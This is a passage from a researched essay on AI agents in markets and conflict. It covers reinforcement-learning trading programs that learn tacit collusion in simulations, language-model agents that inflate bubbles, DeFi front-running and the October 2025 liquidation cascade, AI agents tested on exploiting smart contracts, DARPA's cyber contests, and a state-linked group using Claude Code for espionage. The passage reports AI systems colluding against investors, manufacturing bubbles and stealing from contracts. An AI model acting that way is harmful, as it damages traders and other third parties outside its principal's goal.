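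This assumes that a trader always detects cheating. In the simulated market, an informed trader can't see the other's order, only the price, which the noise traders also move. If a trader detects cheating with probability *q*, the required weight rises to 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.67 for detection half the time and 0.91 for detection one time in ten. False alarms, in which random orders trigger punishment when no one has cheated, raise the required weight further.

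Dou and colleagues proved that in their market, punishment can sustain collusion only when there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news. When few investors ignore news, the market maker mainly tries to work out the true value from the orders. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price reveals too little about what each of them did.

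### How the programs learn

The simulations replace the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). Each program receives three numbers: the last round's price, the last round's true value and this round's true value. It doesn't receive the other program's orders, and nothing in its data identifies a competitor.

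The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and order size. With 31 price levels, ten possible values in each of the two rounds and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. The order sizes run from slightly below the cartel quantity to slightly above the competitive one, or from 290 to 410 shares in the dollar example. The ideal cheat of 450 shares isn't available, but an order of 410 would still earn about $2,009.

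Each entry estimates the profit from placing that order now plus the profit expected in later rounds. After every round the program updates one entry. It adds the profit just made to 0.95 times the highest estimate for the next situation, then sets the entry to 99% of its old value plus 1% of that sum. Early in training the program mostly picks orders at random, but the random picks gradually die out and it picks the order with the highest estimate instead.

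### Collusion by punishment

In the market with little noise and many investors who ignored news, the programs scored about 0.75, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. They got there in stages:

1. While both programs trade at random, large orders pay best, so their estimates rise.
2. As the random trials fade, both programs place large orders at once. Profits fall, and so do the estimates for large orders in every situation.
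3. In situations where the last price had moved only moderately towards the true value, the estimates for large orders eventually fall below those for small ones. Both programs switch to small orders there. Small orders keep the next price moderate too, so the same situation keeps coming back, with good profits each time.
4. In situations where the last price had moved strongly towards the true value, large orders still have the highest estimates, so both programs keep placing them.

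The last two stages together work as a threat. If either program trades too heavily, it pushes the price too far, and both programs then compete hard. Neither program represents this as punishment. The table has high numbers for large orders when the price has moved too far, and for small orders when it hasn't.

Dou and colleagues checked this by interfering with trained programs. They added an unexpected random order that moved the price against both programs. When this order was about 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs on average carried on as before. When it was 2.5% or more, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount whether it was 2.5% or 15%, and responded more weakly in the round after that. In another test, they forced one program to trade too heavily for a single round. That program gained and the other lost, but in the next round both traded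 aggressively and lost.

In the most informative test, the programs could not see the last round's price. They could no longer learn the punishment, and the collusion score fell to zero. Since nothing else about the market had changed, this is strong evidence that the programs had been using the price to monitor each other.

### Collusion by mistake

With 1,000 times as much noise, a program can infer almost nothing from the price about what the other program did, so punishment can't work. The programs still made higher profits than they would have under competition because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

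Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a cautious one is worth 9. If noise traders happen to buy at the same moment as the program, the price jumps and the program takes a heavy loss. A few such losses might push its estimate for the large order down to 8. The program then switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If lucky results instead raise the estimate to 12, the program keeps placing the large order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back to 10.

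The programs drop large orders too early because those orders are more exposed to noise. Each program therefore behaves as if it were risk-averse. Because both make the same mistake, they trade less and earn more than they would under competition.

When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily in this market, it gained and the other lost, as before. But the other program didn't respond, and the first went back to its cautious order in the next round. A trader who understood the situation would have kept placing the larger order. Dou and colleagues describe the two routes as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Collusion was strongest when noise was either very low or very high.

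Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, soon objected that none of this is collusion, because collusion requires a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues rule one out themselves. This seems fair for over-pruning, where neither program reacts to the other, but less convincing where each program's restraint depends on what happens if it stops. Either way, the lack of an agreement is a problem for regulators, because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and an investigator would find neither in the two firms' emails.

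### Who pays

In the low-noise market, each program made an average profit of about 54 per round in the simulation's units, and the investors who ignored news lost a total of about 108. The programs would have earned most of this profit without colluding, because they had better information. If collusion raised profits by 10%, it accounts for only about 5 of each program's 54. In the noisier market, each program again made about 54, with 88 of their combined profit coming from the investors who ignored news and 20 from noise traders.

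The damage to prices may matter more. In the dollar example, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way from the average to the true value, while a perfect cartel moves it only halfway. Across the experiments, for both routes to collusion, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity (the market absorbed unexpected orders less easily).

As the number of informed programs rose from two to nine, collusion generally weakened and prices improved, although in the low-noise market collusion didn't start to weaken until there were four programs. The weight the programs placed on future profits strongly affected collusion by punishment, as expected in a repeated game, but hardly affected collusion by over-pruning.

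### Bubbles and planning

Each asset in these experiments lasts one round, so traders cannot buy it to resell later at a higher price. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, summarise two follow-up studies from 2026 on bubbles, in which prices rise well above value because traders expect them to rise further. In the first, Dou and co-authors gave reinforcement-learning traders noisy information about a bubble. Depending on the market, the traders either failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, or learned to ride the bubble together, which made it worse.

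The other study added planning modules, which let programs work through the consequences of several moves. In markets with strong feedback trading, where other investors buy because prices have risen, these programs learned to create bubbles as well as exploit them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as coordinating to manipulate feedback investors. This is worrying because developers are adding the ability to plan to AI agents. The contrast between the two bubble results is also a reason not to assume that cleverer traders always make markets less stable, since much depends on who else is trading.

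Language models can produce bubbles without any of this training. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) simulated markets of 20 or 24 agents built on 14 leading language models. Each share paid an average of 0.7 per round while cash earned 5%, so a share was always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. Prices still rose into bubbles in some sessions, and the agents in those sessions wrote of chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Bubbles were smaller when the instructions were designed to suppress these habits and larger when they were designed to encourage them. The people who write an agent's instructions may therefore have more influence over it than the owner of a Q-learning table has over the table, at least when the problem comes from habits learned from human writing.

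In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). A year earlier he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, though he mentioned herding as something to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about the present and the later one was about what agents could do. The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment also looked at what happens when agents at different firms respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Neither Hall nor the Financial Policy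 Committee is reported to have found a case of agents colluding on a real exchange.

### How far the evidence reaches

The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before the programs' strategies settled. At one round per second during US trading hours, that is between about three and a half years and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This is true and makes the time less of an obstacle, but it creates another difficulty for collusion by punishment. Their programs learned alongside each other, whereas two rival firms would train theirs separately, each against simulated competitors it had built itself. It is an open question whether programs trained separately would fall into the same pattern when they met. Over-pruning looks more likely to survive separate training, because it doesn't depend on anyone's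 response.

The need for long training may also be a limit of Q-learning more than of AI in general. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that price-setting agents built on language models charged more than the competitive price within a few hundred rounds. Language models are trained on text that describes price wars, so they don't have to learn about them by trial and error.

The other assumptions also favour collusion. Two traders with identical, perfect information can coordinate more easily than dozens of firms with different opinions, and in real markets new firms can enter when profits are unusually high. But Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs a longer memory strengthened collusion enforced by punishment, so better programs may collude more effectively than the simple ones they tested.

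Direct evidence from live exchanges is scarce, partly because collusion is hard to measure there. Regulators, unlike experimenters, don't know the asset's true value or the competitive profit. The nearest real cases involve petrol stations and human dealers. Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose substantially once both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In the 1990s, Christie and Schultz noticed that human dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Those dealers could talk to one another, so the case is weak evidence about machines, but it does suggest that traders can sustain collusion with very few moves. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so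 the technique has reached real exchanges.

Trading algorithms can learn to collude without being autonomous agents. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with AI serving as supervised assistants and as constrained modules that carry out trades. The programs in the simulations are modules of this kind, since they only turn information from their owners' researchers into orders. Keeping AI bounded may prevent other problems, but it does not prevent collusion.

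### Are markets really closed?

The economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors argue that the financial system is too complex for rule-makers to anticipate what an optimising system will find. If they are right, the contrast between orderly markets and open-ended conflict is overstated. Each exchange is surrounded by thousands of contracts, lenders, trading venues and legal jurisdictions, which a firm can combine in ways that no regulator has considered. Breeden acknowledged in June that the Bank's "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

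The collusion experiments support Danielsson's argument only in part. Economists described collusion by punishment in the 1980s, long before any program learned it, so it was foreseeable. The law misses it because liability depends on agreement and intent, and legislators could change that. Over-pruning supports the argument better. A regulator who understood only punishment might limit the programs' memory without foreseeing that, as Dou and colleagues warn, such limits could make over-pruning worse.

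How much the objection matters also depends on what an AI system can do. A program that only chooses among 15 order sizes can't invent a new kind of loan or move its business to another country, so it faces a closed market even if its owner doesn't. An agent that can open accounts, sign contracts or attack the code other traders rely on would face much more of the system Danielsson has in mind. Firms could therefore weaken the four market features by letting their agents do more kinds of things.

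### Rival states and hackers

The experiments strongly support lesson 5 within markets. Programs given only a narrow goal and a choice of order size learned a strategy that harmed everyone else. Whether the same thing would happen between hostile states or hackers depends on whether their conflicts meet the conditions for collusion by punishment: repeated play, moves that rivals can observe at least indirectly, and a reward that a program can measure.

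Rival states face one another repeatedly, often for decades, but a successful surprise attack can be worth far more than a round of cheating in a market, and it may end the game. If cheating yields 5 instead of 2 in the repeated-game example, the required weight on the next round rises from 0.5 to 0.875. A government that doubts it will survive until the next round won't give that round so much weight. States also see only some of each other's moves. Satellites can detect tanks, but the victim of a cyber intrusion may not notice it for months and may then blame the wrong country. The analogy is weakest on the reward, because a government has no measure, after each move, of how much safer it has become. Programs acting for rival states are therefore unlikely to stumble into collusion the way they do in the simulated market.

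Leaders, or AI systems that can reason about strategy, could still deliberately reach a tacit understanding. This might be welcome, for example if two states' systems learned to leave each other's power grids alone. The arrangement would resemble market collusion only if it harmed somebody outside it, such as a smaller country that both sides felt free to attack.

Criminal hackers are closer to traders because they can count ransom payments and make thousands of attempts. But they hide their moves and change their names, which makes it hard for one gang to detect and punish another's cheating. Their main opponents are their victims and the police, and they have little to collude about with either. Over-pruning needs only repeated trials and a noisy reward, so an attack program trained on ransom payments could develop it. The program would then probably give up too early on some methods of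 attack, which is not the harm that regulators fear in markets.

So the evidence for learned collusion applies only weakly to hackers and not at all to states. Lesson 5 extends beyond collusion, though, and applies wherever success is measured by a score that leaves out harm to others. A criminal gang already has such a score in the money it takes, and a state has one when its commanders settle for a proxy they can count.

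## Decentralised finance, where code sets most of the rules

Cryptocurrency markets are close to an experiment on the four market features. Traders measure their results in money, minute by minute, as on a stock exchange. But no authority can halt trading for everyone, and in much of the market a program can do far more than send, amend or cancel an order. If halts work worse in these markets, or narrow goals do more harm, those two differences are the likely causes. They are not the only possible ones, since crypto traders can also borrow much more than most share traders and their markets never close.

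### Exchanges with and without an owner

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, borrowing and trading through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out. Anyone can send a smart contract instructions, and it carries them out automatically if its code allows. The computers add new transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks. Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts much of DeFi, adds a block about every 12 seconds.

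Many people who trade crypto never use a smart contract. They trade on a centralised exchange such as Binance, a company that holds its customers' money and matches their orders on its own computers. Binance can freeze an account, stop trading or pay compensation, so it is a kind of referee, but only for its own customers. On a decentralised exchange, public code carries out the trades and no company holds the money.

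The label "decentralised" is a poor guide to who can intervene in a market. Hyperliquid, a large exchange that counts as decentralised, runs an order book on its own blockchain. In March 2025 a trader's bets on an obscure token threatened to cost the exchange's shared fund millions of dollars. The blockchain's operators voted to drop the token and closed every position at a price that left the fund with a profit. The London Metal Exchange did something similar with nickel, but it had a published rulebook and answered to a regulator.

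### Buying a place in the queue

On a stock exchange, nobody can pay to get ahead of an earlier order at the same price. On Ethereum, a transaction often waits in public view before it enters a block. Whoever assembles the block decides the order of its transactions, and traders can pay for a particular position. DL News, a crypto news outlet, describes the resulting profit, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), as money made from how transactions are ordered.

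Suppose a smart contract holds a pool of 1,320 tokens and $100,000. Like many decentralised exchanges, it sets its price by keeping the product of those two numbers constant, in this case at 132 million. If there are no fees, a customer who pays in $10,000 raises the pool's dollars to $110,000. Its tokens must fall to 1,200, so the customer gets 120.

Now suppose a bot sees that order waiting and gets its own $10,000 purchase in first, taking the 120 tokens. The customer's $10,000 then buys only 100 tokens and moves the pool to $120,000 and 1,100 tokens. The bot immediately sells its 120 tokens back for about $11,803, which leaves the pool with about $108,197 and 1,220 tokens. The bot has made about $1,803 within one block, and the customer has paid $100 a token instead of about $83.

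The customer can set a minimum number of tokens to accept, but the bot can read that limit too and buy just enough that the customer receives only the minimum. Some customers avoid the public queue by sending orders privately to the firms that assemble blocks, but they must then trust those firms not to do the same.

All three transactions are ordinary trades. The profit comes from the sequence in which the pool handled them, which no trader controls on a stock exchange. The bot therefore traded in the market and also influenced how it processed trades. High-frequency trading firms also spend heavily to be first, but a US stock exchange can't sell them a place directly in front of a specific customer.

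### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

Queue-jumping costs customers a little at a time, but the largest sudden loss in crypto came from a much more familiar kind of trading, in contracts called perpetual futures. These are bets on a price with no end date, and traders can make them with mostly borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on bitcoin would lose the whole stake if the price fell 10%. To avoid covering any loss beyond the stake, the exchange automatically sells the position before that point, which traders call a liquidation.

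*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the October cascade to 20:50 UTC on Friday the 10th, when President Trump announced new tariffs on China. The US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend 50 minutes earlier. At its lowest, bitcoin was down more than a tenth on the day, and many smaller coins lost over half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, a record, and thought the true figure was higher because some exchanges report only some of their liquidations.

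Forced selling triggered more forced selling, as happens with stop orders. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes this process as subcritical, meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one more on average. A subcritical loop can still do a lot of damage. If each dollar of forced selling triggered another 80 cents, one dollar would lead to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 dollars of selling before the effect died away. Such a loop needs a push from outside, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a halt, because frightened sellers may calm down during a pause. October 2025 is the only major cascade in the study with direct records of liquidations, so the next one may behave differently.

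Exchanges keep insurance funds for positions that they can't close in time. That night the funds ran out, and several venues turned to auto-deleveraging at the same time, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). In a futures contract one trader's gain is another's loss, so when the loser can't pay, auto-deleveraging closes some of the winners' positions and cuts off their profit. Binance, Hyperliquid and almost every centralised exchange use the same formula to choose which winners' positions to close. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted $2.05 billion of these closures on Hyperliquid for the coins it covered, concentrated in the five minutes from 21:16.

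Auto-deleveraging kept the exchanges solvent but shifted risk to traders. If a firm owned a coin and had bet against it as insurance, the exchange could close that bet without warning, leaving the firm with an unprotected, falling asset and good reason to sell it.

Binance valued some customers' collateral at prices from its own order book, where a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while trading near a dollar elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a comparison of seven crypto cascades, labels the October cascade a collateral failure because of this pricing problem, although Binance said the token slipped only after the steepest falls in the wider market.

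No halt covered all these venues. About 26 minutes passed between the start of the cascade and Hyperliquid's forced closures, which was plenty of time for a market-wide authority to act, but none existed. An exchange that paused alone would have left its customers unable to close their positions while prices moved elsewhere, and it would probably have lost business to rivals that stayed open. A halt works only if someone has authority over everyone and those who carry on gain no lasting advantage, and neither condition was met here.

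A common halt would also need a common signal. *Where does the criticality live?* found that early-warning signs differed from one cascade to the next. That would matter little for a circuit breaker that reacts to a falling price, but it would rule out one designed to act in advance. A more basic obstacle is that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so the study had to infer them from other figures, whereas investigators of the 2010 crash had every E-mini trade.

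Customers imposed some discipline afterwards. Open interest, the total value of outstanding bets, fell by nearly half at Hyperliquid and stayed down, while Binance and a smaller rival, Lighter, returned to their earlier levels. *Autodeleveraging* reports that many people blamed this on Hyperliquid's aggressive closures. If they were right, exchanges have a reason to treat their own customers better next time, though they have much less reason to care about harm to customers of other exchanges.

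### AI agents that attack smart contracts

On 10 October, nearly all the damage came from buying and selling. Smart contracts also let a program make money by exploiting mistakes in their code to take other people's funds. In November 2025, for example, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a decentralised exchange.

In a study published by Anthropic in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how well AI agents could exploit flaws in smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and ran ten leading models against simulated copies of the blockchains. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a working attack, and succeeded if its balance rose by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. With eight attempts at each contract, the models together succeeded on 207 of them, about 51%, and took $550.1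 million in simulated money.

Models' training data may include accounts of old attacks, so a fairer test uses only contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the success rate had been 2% and the takings about $5,000. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the takings had doubled every 1.3 months. That estimate is less reliable than the rise in the success rate, because two contracts supplied 92% of the money and the trend depends heavily on when models first managed to exploit them.

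The researchers also used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 to search for unknown flaws in 2,849 recently launched contracts, again in simulation. Each agent found two, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw, too little to interest most human thieves. But the computing needed for a successful attack was falling by about a fifth with each generation of Claude models, so an attack that barely broke even in late 2025 would soon have paid well.

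Models have continued to improve at attacking smart contracts. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a separate test of smart-contract security. GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 72% of its attack tasks, while GPT-5, about six months older, completed about 32%. The tasks differ from those in the Anthropic study, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

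People set the goal, time limit and tools for these agents, and left them free mainly in what code they could write. The agents therefore didn't need to pursue broad aims of their own over months to compete with skilled human attackers.

The study measures agents' ability to exploit flaws but provides little evidence about whether they would choose to, because the researchers told them to find a flaw and exploit it. They also gave each agent a million units of currency, which real attackers would have to borrow. An agent told only to make money might never consider theft. On a stock exchange, though, it couldn't steal this way even if it tried, because no valid order has that effect.

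### Is whatever the code permits allowed?

Some people in crypto believe that "code is law", meaning that anyone may do whatever a smart contract lets them do. If courts agreed, legal oversight of these markets would be even weaker. Two American prosecutions have tested the idea.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of a token belonging to Mango Markets, a decentralised exchange. He then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' money, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest. He called the episode a successful and legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025.

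Mango's code mattered only to the wire fraud acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out the judge's reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that pressing its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. Mango had also valued the collateral itself, so Eisenberg hadn't made any false statement to the platform. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) explain in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* that the judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes another limit on the "code is law" defence. What Mango's software allowed had no bearing on whether Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges were lawful, because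 those trades affected the broader market.

Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud ruling. They argue that the word "borrow" plainly implies repayment, that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest, and that fraud doesn't require a written contract. They also say that Mango was ordinary software under human control, much like a bank's program for approving loans, since people could pause it and did so after Eisenberg's trades. This seems to be their best point, because it weakens the idea that Eisenberg was dealing only with a machine. The appeal appears to be pending.

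The other case concerned the order of transactions. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million in April 2023 from three traders whose bots made money by getting ahead of other people's orders. The brothers had set up validators, the computers that add blocks to Ethereum. According to the indictment, they lured the bots with bait trades, used a software bug to see inside a pending block, and altered the block so that the bots ended up with tokens they couldn't easily sell. The alleged scheme gave the brothers more control over the order of transactions than the bots had.

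The brothers' lawyer, like Eisenberg's, stressed the lack of any terms of service. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that Ethereum had automatically charged the brothers a penalty for submitting an invalid signature, and that Judge Jessica Clarke asked the lawyer whether this penalty worked like a rule. He said it was merely a "disincentive". On that view the penalty is a fee, and anyone expecting to make $25 million will willingly pay it. Prosecutors replied that the published specifications for the software described it as preventing validators from modifying blocks, and that its developer had fixed the bug within a day.

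A jury deadlocked in November 2025, and Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. She found no evidence that they had made a material misrepresentation, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports, and noted that their transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The acquittal is probably final, because the US Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury deadlocks. Eisenberg's case is different because the appeals court could restore a guilty verdict.

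Wire fraud requires deception, and both judges found too little of it. Neither declared that code is law, and Clarke said she wasn't deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged. Her remark about regulated markets still shows how much a referee contributes before any trial. Navinder Sarao's spoofing program also sent only valid orders, but Congress had banned spoofing in futures markets, so prosecutors had a rule to apply. Congress could write a rule for transaction ordering too.

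### Private referees and the gaps between them

DeFi does police itself to some extent. Anyone can look for flaws in public code, including people who want to fix them, and developers can run the same AI agents on a contract before launching it. When Xiao and colleagues found a flaw in a live contract whose developers didn't respond, they began working with a security group called SEAL to rescue the money. An anonymous white-hat, a hacker who breaks into systems to protect them, got to the money first and returned all of it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find anyone to contact about the other flaw, and four days later a thief took about $1,000.

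These rescues depend on luck and goodwill, and an abandoned contract may have nobody able to repair it. Larger projects have better options. Developers can build a pause button into a contract, and a blockchain's operators can agree to change its software to reverse a theft if the money is still on the chain. Gnosis Chain did this to recover $9 million lost in the Balancer attack, according to DL News.

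Lesson 4, that halts and limits imposed from outside can contain failures, therefore still holds in crypto wherever somebody controls a venue. Mango's managers could pause Mango and Gnosis Chain's operators could rewrite their own ledger, but neither could control a cascade across a dozen exchanges. Faster software wouldn't have solved that problem on 10 October, because the exchanges already had automatic safeguards that acted within minutes, and each one protected its own venue partly at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong.

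Lesson 5, that a narrow goal and few permitted actions don't rule out harmful strategies, is more worrying when a program has many permitted actions. The colluding programs in the simulated market could do little harm beyond trading too cautiously. If a program can send any instruction to any smart contract, the same kind of search could lead it to much more harmful strategies, from getting its transactions processed ahead of other people's to taking all the funds a contract holds.

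Measurable payoffs make this search easier. An attacker's program can test attacks on a private copy of the blockchain any number of times, and its balance immediately shows whether each one worked. Of the four features, crypto keeps measurable payoffs most fully, and without a strong referee they help thieves as much as traders.

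## Cyber contests, from DARPA's refereed match to real networks

Most attacks on computer networks, unlike thefts from smart contracts, have no clear result, and nobody is in charge of all the networks involved. But hacking is also a sport, with rounds, referees and scores, so we can compare the same kind of conflict in a setting much like a stock exchange and in one with hardly any of an exchange's features.

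### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The cyber contest most like a financial exchange was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Nobody could help them once play began. Each system received the same unfamiliar programs, all with security flaws, and had to keep its own copies working, repair them, and find inputs that would break its rivals' copies.

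The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs request services from an operating system through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, while DECREE had seven, according to a summary from Tufts University. The seven calls let a program send data, receive it, wait for it, reserve memory, release memory, get random numbers and stop. A program could not open a file or contact another computer. DARPA also kept the competing systems off the internet, and a robotic arm carried discs of results from them to the commentators.

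The organisers awarded points over 96 rounds, according to Born to Engineer's *‘Mayhem’ reigns in Cyber Grand Challenge*. A system's score for each program in each round was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well and how fast the system's own copy still worked. Security was 2 if no rival broke that copy and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies the system broke.

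If a system left a program unchanged, it earned 200 points a round when no rival could break the program and 100 when one could. Breaking three rivals' copies raised the 200 to 300. Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, which scored zero. If rivals were breaking the program every round, the repair made up for the lost points after two rounds. If they weren't, the system lost 200 points by installing it, and lost another 40 in every later round if the repair cut availability to 0.8.

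### How Mayhem won

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the contest. It looked for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is fast, but it gets stuck at checks that random changes rarely pass. If a program accepts only inputs that begin with a particular four-byte code, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, works out what conditions it must meet to pass each check, and solves for them. It is slow but handles that sort of check easily. Mayhem passed promising inputs between the two methods, then turned the flaws it found into attacks and repairs.

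Slides from ISSISP, a summer school on software security, rank Mayhem sixth of seven on the contest's measures of both attack and defence. It came first in availability. It also did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data, which led the blogger fuzyll to ask in *the only winning move* (2016) whether the best strategy was not to play. This was a serious question because the scoring formula multiplied everything else by availability, so a system could do well mainly by not damaging its own programs.

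That result depended on DARPA's scoring formula, much as a trading program's success depends on how an exchange ranks orders. The contest had all four market features. Nobody could change the rules during play, and a system could do little except submit repairs, attacks and network filters. DARPA ran every program on its own hardware, so it knew which attacks had worked and could stop the game at any time. It also scored the results every few minutes in a single unit. Under those conditions machines could play without people, as they can on an exchange.

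The machines couldn't yet beat the best people. DARPA (2016) noted that Mayhem was the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference held the same week. The organisers used the Cyber Grand Challenge format that year, as LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) explains. The format suited Mayhem, but it finished last of 15 teams.

### Real software without an opponent

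DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and replaced DECREE with open-source software that people use, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes the change as a move from a "contrived computer architecture" to software that matters to hospitals and energy systems. But under DARPA's new design, the systems no longer attacked one another. They only looked for flaws and repaired them, so the contest resembled real conflict less than the first one had.

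Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using its code, logs and scores. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to keep them out of the models' training data. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6. Late answers lost up to half their value, and a system that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its total score. Without that penalty, the security company Theori would have finished second.

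DARPA planted 70 flaws, and the teams together found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA also published rates of 86% found and 68% patched, which match these totals if they are divided by the 63 flaws in the scored part of the contest. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 had patches.

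The most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. A proof, a patch and a correct judgement on a bug report each count as a separate task, and count again for each team that succeeded. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. This second figure is harsh because the seven teams duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws, which it leaves out. A company paying for a repaired program should probably expect a cost between the two.

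### Language models and older tools

All seven systems used fuzzing, and six used language models to write starting inputs for it. Zhang and colleagues tested the older method, plain fuzzing, by itself. With plenty of computing power and none of the contest's complications, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format. Six of the contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, mostly because they used language models. A model can read the code that checks an input and write an input that passes, which is roughly what symbolic execution did for Mayhem.

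Reliability affected the ranking more than cleverness did. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. A person could have cleared the disk in minutes. Team Atlanta's system kept running through all seven phases and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up.

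The patches were also less reliable than they looked. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the same flaws with two general patching tools, then had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that between 38% and 46% were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and one fixed an image library but made it draw the wrong colours along edges. The two top-scoring contest systems did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. The automatic score was therefore only a rough guide to whether the software was fixed, even with a referee, a known set of flaws and a test for each one.

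After the contest, the teams released their code. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on the contest's cloud, which no longer existed. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. By March 2026, the teams had used their own systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The methods worked outside the contest, but only after people had rebuilt the infrastructure that DARPA used to provide.

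### The 2025 espionage campaign

Conflict on real networks has an opponent and no referee. The best-documented case in which AI did most of the work is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

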